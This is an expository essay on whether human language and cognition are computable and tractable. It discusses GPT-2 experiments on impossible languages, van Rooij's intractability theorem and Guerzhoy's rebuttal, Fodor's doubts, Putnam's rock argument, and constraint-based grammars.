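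Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already proved that transformers are Turing-complete. As Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) note in *Mission*, this requires arbitrary precision and an unlimited number of steps, and real models have neither. GPT-2 processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full windows of text, a finite number, so GPT-2 on its own is a finite automaton. If it could also read and rewrite an unlimited file, it would be like the 1943 net with a tape.

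Kallini and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn many formal languages, including some regular ones. One possible explanation they mention for why the models still produce fluent English is that human language needs only a theoretically weak machine. This explanation fits the evidence from Swiss German.

### Languages that nobody speaks

A machine that can compute a language may still learn it very differently from a child. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". An impossible language has rules of a kind that no human language uses, such as rules that depend on counting words.

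Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by training small versions of GPT-2 from scratch, some on English and others on systematically altered English. They measured each model's perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The examples below apply slightly simplified versions of some of the alterations to *he cleans his very messy shelf*.

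| Alteration | Example | Difficulty compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | *messy he shelf his cleans very* | Hardest of all |
| One fixed random order for each sentence length | *very he shelf cleans messy his* | Much harder |
| Every other word first, then the rest | *he his messy cleans very shelf* | Slightly harder |
| Reversed order | *shelf messy very his cleans he* | Slightly harder |
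| Verb ending moved four words later | *he clean his very messy shelf -s* | Barely harder |

GPT-2 always learned English most easily, which contradicts the claim of "equal facility". In a closer test of verb endings, it learned to predict an ending four words after the verb, but it was better at predicting one right next to the verb, as in English.

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that any learner would find the shuffled languages hard, because randomly ordered sentences have no word order to learn and a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They consider the reversed and counting languages the informative cases, and GPT-2 learned these almost as easily as English. Their criticism of the shuffled languages is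 fair, although the small remaining difference between English and the reversed and counting languages still needs explaining.

The gap is less consistent in other languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested 12 languages from four families and found that GPT-2 did better on nearly every real language than on altered versions of it. In Italian, though, swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. GPT-2 also did worse on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English whose tokens had been shuffled in groups of three. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, altered each of nine languages in six ways and found that GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 28 of 54 comparisons, no better than chance. They split text into tokens differently and changed some training settings, and they concede that these choices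 might have affected the outcome.

One proposed explanation for the preference, where it appears, is that tokens that help predict each other are usually close together in real languages. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this with artificial languages made by interleaving several independent sequences, so that neighbouring symbols carried no information about one another. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on all of them. But it learned them more slowly than languages that placed the same sequences one after another, and the delay generally grew with the distance between related symbols. A model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one showed no such delay.

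It is also unclear how badly people learn impossible languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, by coauthors of Kallini's study, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) describes narrower human evidence, that impossible structures progressively inhibit the brain's language networks, and notes that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest adjusting models, for example by weakening their memory, until they learn more like people. That seems a better use of these experiments than judging language models as a whole.

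If English is computable, so are all the altered languages. A short program can reverse a string, so a decision procedure for English can be turned into one for reversed English. Chomsky's complaint is about how models learn, and a model that learned exactly as children do would still be a Turing machine.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Bowers and Mitchell add that language models need many orders of magnitude more words than children hear. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that even if human cognition is computation, no feasible method can produce anything like it by learning from examples.

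They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance. The margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia's method is allowed to fall short of even this margin most of the time. The proof that the task is intractable goes as follows.

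1. Take another source of samples, in which each string x comes with a single bit y. Either some small, efficient program always predicts y from x, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no feasible method can always tell which of these is the case.
3. Suppose that Ingenia had a feasible method for her own task. One could give it these samples, as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour.
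4. One could then test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If any of them beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did after enough attempts, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. This would be a feasible solution to Hirahara's problem, so Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They say the same of models of a single broad capacity, such as language. The result holds even if human thinking is tractable.

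Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 3. Hirahara's samples can follow almost any pattern, but human behaviour follows particular ones. The proof therefore shows that no feasible method can learn every pattern, which was already well known, and leaves open whether such a method could learn the human ones. The same reasoning, with "human behaviour" replaced by "labels for photographs", would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, though computers have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

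Guerzhoy also considers the reply that the theorem covers only sources a machine can sample in polynomial time, a restriction van Rooij has implied is significant. But it still admits sources unlike any human being, including ones that regularly produce ungrammatical nonsense or whose outputs come from a cryptographic code. Another way to repair the proof would be to point out that people can carry out very complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, some of which cannot be learned from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that learning them may be easier if the training examples include the intermediate steps. Including such steps made the problem with the cups manageable for a transformer.

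His objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The conclusion about existing systems is weaker still. Intractability describes how a problem's difficulty grows with input size, so it doesn't limit how well a particular model can handle conversations of ordinary length. Beating chance is also a very low standard for language, because a random string of letters is almost never a reply a person would give.

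### Five kinds of scepticism

Many other arguments against language models are unclear about what kind of limit they allege. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts them into five kinds by what they imply about producing language at a human level.

| Kind | Claim | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No Turing machine can do it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
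| Complexity | A Turing machine could do it, but not in a feasible time | Fodor's doubts about finding relevant beliefs |
| Learnability | A machine could do it feasibly, but a language model can't learn how from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem |
| Representation capacity | A language model's network can't contain the necessary mechanism | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with programs that predict from the last few words |
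| Category error | Producing language is not a computational process at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that a model can't learn meaning from text alone |

Only the arguments about computability, and some of those alleging a category error, contradict the computability assumption. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the others are really about learnability. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, which language models lack. Guerzhoy replies that a large enough network could in principle contain such a model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text.

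This finding partly reflects his method. When a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats this by default as a claim about learnability, because theorems about neural networks suggest that they can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. But the standard theorems concern inputs of a fixed size. The example of the cups suggests that a transformer's capacity can be a limit when the input has no maximum length and the model can't output intermediate steps.

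Guerzhoy also presents a dilemma for critics who think that everything in nature is physical and that no feasible process could produce speakers of human language. Since such speakers did arise on Earth, he argues, either problems that look intractable are tractable or an exponentially unlikely event took place. His own objection to van Rooij's theorem suggests a way out. Intractability is a property of a family of problems of increasing size, and evolution had to solve only one of them. An engineer building an artificial speaker also has only one problem to solve, and can start with an enormous record of what existing speakers have said.

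## Whether computability should be a founding assumption

Engineers can build language models without deciding whether human language is computable, but theorists of the mind have usually decided this in advance. In *The mode of computing*, Pineda (2024) calls the claim that the mind is a Turing machine computation "the central tenet of current cognitive studies". People have defended this assumption for quite different reasons, and some critics think linguists and psychologists need a stricter one, or none at all.

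### A hypothesis about speakers

In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) argues that whether the brain computes is an empirical question. Digital computers and stomachs are both mechanisms, but only the computers compute, and research on neurons must show which of the two the brain resembles. That research bears mainly on the computational theory of mind, because even if the brain worked more like a stomach, a Turing machine might still reproduce everything a speaker says.

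The computability assumption is hard to test, because a lookup table fits any finite record of behaviour. But some records would still count against it. Suppose a woman could tell whether any program would eventually halt, which no algorithm can do. Testers could check her answers by running the programs she said would halt, and could settle some of the others by proof.

Any program that matched her on all programs of up to n bits would itself need roughly n bits or more. If it were much shorter, a few extra instructions would let it run all the programs of up to n bits that halt, collect their outputs, and print the first string not among them. The enlarged program would still have fewer than n bits, so its own output would have to be among those it collected, which is a contradiction. As the testers moved on to longer programs, every computable explanation of her success would therefore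 have to grow, while the explanation that she can recognise halting programs would stay the same length. Linguists prefer an unbounded grammar to a list of sentences for much the same reason.

Hintikka's argument about *any* suggests a linguistic version of this test. Speakers' judgements of grammar would have to track logical truth, and the sentence about the villagers and Chris suggests they don't. Nobody has found a record of the required kind, though few people have looked, so the hypothesis has not been refuted.

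Theorists often use the assumption to rule theories out. Iris van Rooij, who later worked on the theorem about learning from human behaviour, explains in her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003), that anyone who applies the Church-Turing thesis to cognition can reject "on theoretical grounds" a theory that credits people with an uncomputable function. When the assumption is used this way, it is no longer tested, so it needs another defence.

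### A rule of method

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered such a defence in 1978. A theory of how people understand sentences explains nothing if one of its parts is a little person in the head who understands sentences. The theorist must keep dividing the parts until the smallest need no intelligence and do only what "any fool can do". By the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do that too.

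Piccinini accepts this argument for theories that explain behaviour by procedures, but not for all theories. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already ruled out little people in explanations in 1961, without mentioning procedures or Turing. A part such as stomach acid can be unintelligent without following a procedure. Siegelmann and Sontag's neural networks have no little person inside them, since each neuron only multiplies, adds and cuts off extreme values. Yet with the right real-valued weight, such a network can solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, although the network is physically implausible.

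Another reason for the rule is that a theory must be explicit enough for other people to work out its consequences. This is a good requirement, but an explicit theory can describe an uncomputable object. Arithmetic is the standard example. If S(y) is the number after y, four equations define addition and multiplication:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

x × 0 = 0

x × S(y) = (x × y) + x

A child can use the rules of addition and multiplication to calculate any sum or product. Together with the ordinary meanings of "not", "and" and "every number", these rules also determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. But no Turing machine can list exactly the true sentences, because they include every truth about which Turing machines never halt.

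Piccinini says Paul and Patricia Churchland missed this distinction in a 1990 article when they wrote that a computer with enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample, because it follows a definite rule but no computer can compute it.

Linguistics also has an example in Hintikka's thesis, which gives an exact condition for when *any* is grammatical. The thesis is probably false, but it is precise enough that critics could test its predictions about particular sentences, such as *Any owl hunts mice*, without a program that lists the sentences of English.

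Modellers also have a practical reason to write programs. The equations for most complicated systems have no exact general solution, so scientists use computers to approximate solutions. Piccinini points out that this method is equally useful for systems that don't compute. An accurate computer model of the brain would therefore not show that the brain computes, just as a computer model of the weather doesn't show that the atmosphere computes.

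### Rocks that compute everything

Any finite behaviour is computable, so calling a speaker's actual behaviour computable is uninformative. Putnam and Searle went further and argued that almost any physical object computes almost anything. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program.

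Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality* gives a proof that seems to show that a rock runs every automaton without inputs. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock is in a different exact physical state at each of seven moments, r₁ to r₇. If A is defined as "r₁, r₃, r₅ or r₇" and B as "r₂, r₄ or r₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. Similar definitions work for any other automaton without inputs.

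Chalmers replied in 1996 that running a program involves more than going through the right sequence once. If the automaton had started in B, it would have gone to A next, and Putnam's definitions don't cover what the rock would have done. Chalmers himself showed that this answer isn't quite enough, because if a rock contains a reliable clock and a dial with many settings, one can define the states so that these "what if" conditions hold too. He therefore requires the automaton's states to have parts, such as the squares of a tape, and each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical object. The parts must also affect one another as the program specifies. A machine with a thousand on-off parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, each of which must lead to the right successor, and an ordinary rock has no chance of meeting that condition.

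Piccinini's later work adds the condition that a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to a rule. A rock has no such function, so it doesn't compute. In 2007 he was already warning against any broader notion of computation, calling it "a Pyrrhic victory" to defend the computational theory of mind by claiming that every physical process is Turing-computable. That claim applies to storms as well as brains, so it explains nothing specific to minds.

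Pineda blocks the triviality argument differently, by holding that "there is no computation without representation and interpretation". On this view the rock doesn't compute, because nobody interprets it the way people interpret what a computer prints. By the same condition, a brain computes only if some process in it does the interpreting, and Pineda thinks we should drop the idea of natural computation if nobody can characterise such a process.

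The triviality argument does little to weaken the computability assumption, even without these replies. Someone who wanted to define a rock's states as judgments of English sentences would first have to know the correct judgments. These definitions would also cover only a finite stretch of the rock's history, whereas the assumption concerns an unlimited number of sentences.

### Computable in a reasonable time

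A computable function may take longer to compute than the universe will last. Van Rooij argues that theories of cognition should therefore assume that people compute only tractable functions. One of her examples is a problem called Vertex Cover. A person would face this problem if they had a hundred beliefs, some pairs of which conflicted, and wanted to remove every conflict by giving up as few beliefs as possible.

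An exhaustive method tries both keeping and dropping each belief, so it may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each of 10¹¹ neurons could check a thousand combinations a second, checking them all would take about 400 million years.

A much faster method is to drop the belief with the most conflicts and repeat until no conflicts are left. For a hundred beliefs this takes roughly 10,000 steps, but it doesn't always find the smallest set of beliefs to drop. Suppose belief C conflicts with A₁, A₂ and A₃, which also conflict with B₁, B₂ and B₃ respectively. The fast method drops C and then one belief from each remaining pair, four in all, when dropping A₁, A₂ and A₃ would have been enough. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the smallest set, and most theorists expect that none exists.

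Many cognitive scientists count a function as tractable only if a machine can compute it in polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this excludes too much. She also accepts functions that a machine can compute in time f(k) × nᵃ, even if f grows very fast. Here n is the size of the input, a is fixed, and k measures some feature of the input that stays small in practice.

Vertex Cover meets this condition if k is the number of beliefs that must be dropped. One of the two beliefs in any conflict has to be among them, so an algorithm can try dropping each in turn, repeat this for the conflicts that remain, and stop after k drops. There are at most 2ᵏ ways to do this, or 1,024 when k is 10, however many beliefs the person has. Moot and Retoré's limit on how deeply categories nest makes deriving a sentence's meaning tractable in a similar way.

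The survey chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* gives some experimental support to the broader definition. It describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and van Rooij's holds. But it also describes a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the computationally harder ones.

*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that an intractable theory can't be rescued by saying that people use shortcuts. If people drop the belief with the most conflicts, they are not finding the smallest set of beliefs to drop, so a theory that says they find it is wrong and the psychologist should revise it.

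Other theorists suppose that evolution gave people suitable shortcuts or specialised modules. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three such proposals and argue that they move the problem of intractability to evolution instead of solving it. That criticism is fair when a theory doesn't explain how the shortcuts evolved, but evolution had to find only one workable set.

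Tractability is a better guide than computability for a psychologist choosing between theories, because it rules out theories that people actually propose. But it is an imperfect guide, since an exponential-time method may be fast enough for a sentence with three quantifiers.

### Fodor's later doubts

Fodor argued in 1975 that computational theories of thinking had no serious rivals. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he still expected them to explain specialised processes, but not the general reasoning that combines information from all the senses and plans what to do. If he is right, a computational theory could explain how people parse sentences but not how they decide what to say next.

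Fodor's argument begins with the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which seriously complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstruct the argument in ten steps, which reduce to five.

1. How much a belief complicates a plan matters to thinking.
2. On the classical computational theory, mental processes respond only to the form of mental representations, and the form of a representation is the same in every context.
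3. A belief must therefore add the same amount of complication to every plan.
4. The thought about the wind doesn't.
5. The classical theory is therefore false.

Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating because Fodor's own definitions contradict one of its premises. Fodor defines a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory or plan when added to it. Such a property can stay the same while its effects differ, just as a key keeps its shape but opens only some locks. So step 3 doesn't follow. A program could take the belief and the plan as a single input and detect that sailing needs wind.

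Ludwig and Schneider treat separately the harder problem of finding the beliefs that matter in the first place. Somebody with a million beliefs could check each one against a plan in a million comparisons. But beliefs may matter only in combination, and a million beliefs form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. A Turing machine could eventually check them all, but it would take a very long time. Psychologists therefore have a reason to want tractable theories, but the size of the search is no reason to think that conversation is uncomputable.

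Fodor's target was *How the Mind Works*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker replies in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that a mind can be a computational system without having a Turing machine's architecture, and that the practical limitations of Turing machines are therefore irrelevant. A different architecture does avoid some of these limitations, since a brain can do many things at once. But computer scientists generally accept what van Rooij calls the Invariance thesis, that the times taken by any two realistic machines differ by at most a polynomial. If a search takes exponential time on a Turing machine, a brain with a different architecture can't do it in polynomial time.

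### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves out

Petters and Jung accept the Church-Turing thesis and don't believe in hypercomputation, but they object to the idea that a Turing machine captures everything of interest about computation. Such a machine receives a finite input, works without interruption and, if it halts, prints a result. They list seven things this description omits.

| Missing feature | Example from computing |
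|---|---|
| Interaction | A program adapts its answers to earlier questions |
| Concurrency | Several programs exchange messages while they run |
| Continuity | An operating system keeps running and never gives a final answer |
| Real time | A computer distinguishes a double-click from two single clicks |
| Richer input | A program receives signals from a camera or other sensor |
| Indeterminacy | A device supplies truly random numbers |
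| Self-reflection | A program examines how it was written or called |

They compare Turing machines to bricks. For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a brick is clay or concrete, but an architect can't learn how to design a house from knowing about bricks. Similarly, a psychologist can't learn how to model a mind from knowing what Turing machines can compute.

Computability alone is too weak an assumption for a model of conversation. People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, interrupt, and change what they are saying when a listener frowns. A Turing machine that took ten years to produce the right words would satisfy this assumption but be useless as a model of a speaker.

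But the missing features don't all create the same difficulty. A Turing machine can find the double-clicks in a list of clicks if the list includes their times. It just can't guarantee an answer before the user gives up. Petters and Jung go too far when they claim that a Turing machine can't do the self-reflection they describe. Their example is a program that distinguishes fun(7) from fun(3+4), which is possible in LISP but not in Java. A Turing machine can run a LISP interpreter, so it can draw the same distinction. They also use self-reflection to answer Searle's Chinese Room argument, but Searle could follow rules for inspecting the rulebook as mechanically as he follows the others.

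### Grammar as a set of constraints

A foundational assumption of generative grammar, according to the linguist Diego Krivochen, is that a language is an infinite set of finite strings. In 2001, Geoffrey Pullum and the philosopher Barbara Scholz proposed that linguists do without this assumption. In their approach, a grammar is a finite collection of statements about the structure of expressions, and an expression is grammatical if every statement is true of its structure. Postal and Johnson's arc-pair grammar had taken this form in 1980.

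One such constraint for English is that every prepositional phrase has a preposition as its head:

∀x[PP(x) → ∃y(Head(x, y) ∧ P(y))]

Here PP(x) means that x is a prepositional phrase, Head(x, y) means that y is the head of x, and P(y) means that y is a preposition. To check *to her office*, one finds the prepositional phrase in its structure and looks for its head. The head is *to*, a preposition, so the constraint holds.

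The ordinary phrase-structure rule PP → P NP doesn't determine by itself which sentences are possible. Only the grammar as a whole does, because its other rules might delete the preposition or move it to the end. A constraint holds or fails by itself, which makes degrees of ungrammaticality easy to describe. *She walk to her office* breaks the constraint on agreement, and *Her walk to her office*, meant as a whole sentence, also breaks the constraint on the form of the subject. A generative grammar just fails to generate either string.

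The constraints also don't determine whether there is a longest sentence. The constraint on prepositions is true of a five-word sentence and would be true of an infinitely long one. A linguist can therefore describe English without first deciding how many sentences it has.

Even when a theory does not assume computability, it tends to follow from the theory's other assumptions. If structures are finite and a machine can check every constraint, it can go through all the possible structures in order of size and list the words of those that satisfy the constraints, so the grammatical sentences are recursively enumerable. Research on logic and trees from the 1960s supports a stronger conclusion. If the structures are ordinary trees and the constraints refer only to nodes and sets of nodes, the sentences form a context-free language, which is decidable.

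Whether a grammar written as a set of constraints is computable depends on the constraints and on the structures they apply to. If phrases can share parts in any pattern and a short sentence can have an unlimited number of silent parts, Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no general method can tell whether a string has a permitted structure. If the constraints include one like Hintikka's, which compares meanings, a machine may not even be able to check whether a given structure is permitted. Pullum and Scholz's approach therefore lets linguists start without assuming computability and find out later whether the grammar they have written is computable.

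### More than one level of power

In *Mixed computation*, Krivochen questions a different assumption, that one level of computing power suits all the structures of a language. One Swiss German construction requires more than context-free power, but it doesn't follow that every Swiss German phrase does. Krivochen bases the argument on repeated and stacked adjectives in English.

| Phrase | Meaning | Structure |
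|---|---|---|
| *a big small country* | A country that is big for a small one | [big [small country]] |
| *an old old man* | A very old man | [old old] [man] |
| *fake fake news* | News that only pretends to be fake | [fake [fake news]] |
| *fake fake news* | Very fake news | [fake fake] [news] |

In *a big small country*, *big* applies to *small country*, so the structure needs one phrase inside another. In *an old old man*, neither *old* applies to the other, and adding a third only intensifies the meaning. A finite automaton can handle this repetition with a loop that reads *old* any number of times without changing state. Much generative grammar requires every structure to branch in two, so one *old* has to combine with *old man*, which wrongly suggests that it applies to *old man* the way *big* applies to *small country*.

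Krivochen gives each part of a sentence the simplest structure that accounts for its meaning. He joins the parts with the operation that tree-adjoining grammars use to insert one piece of structure into another. For *an old old man*, he inserts a flat group, *old old*, into the ordinary structure of *a man*.

In *Divide and...conquer?*, Krivochen (2016) criticises uniform methods for forcing a pattern onto their material. The string *abbabbababbab* has thirteen symbols, so a method that always pairs neighbouring symbols must add an invisible one to complete the seventh pair, even though nothing in the string suggests that it needs another.

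The adjectives are good evidence that a grammar should sometimes assign flat structures. But they are weaker evidence that a language needs several levels of computational power, since a context-free grammar can generate all these phrases and may contain regular parts. Krivochen's point concerns the structures assigned to strings, not the strings. It is also consistent with the computability assumption, because a Turing machine can handle every level he uses and the operation that joins them.

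### One awkward construction

These views would lead a linguist to different decisions if she found a construction like the one Hintikka thought he had found. Suppose her best account of it is explicit and fits speakers' judgements, but defines a set of sentences that no Turing machine can list.

| View of computability | What she would do with her account |
|---|---|
| An empirical hypothesis | Look for a computable rival that is equally simple, and test sentences on which the two accounts disagree |
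| A rule of method | Discard the account if the rule demands computable languages, but keep it if the rule demands only checkable predictions |
| An empty claim | Ignore the result about listing, and study how speakers process the construction |
| Too weak a condition | Reject the account as intractable, and hold any computable replacement to the same standard |
| An incomplete picture of computation | Ask also how quickly people respond to the construction, and how the conversation affects their response |
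| A dispensable assumption | Keep each constraint that is true of the sentences, and treat computability as a separate question |
| No single level of power | Describe this construction separately, without giving the rest of the grammar the same power |

Such a case would be exceptional, since linguists can describe even the Swiss German verbs with a decidable grammar. In everyday work, the demand for tractability makes the most difference. Because of it, she would question a computable theory that requires a listener to work through every possible order of ten quantifiers.
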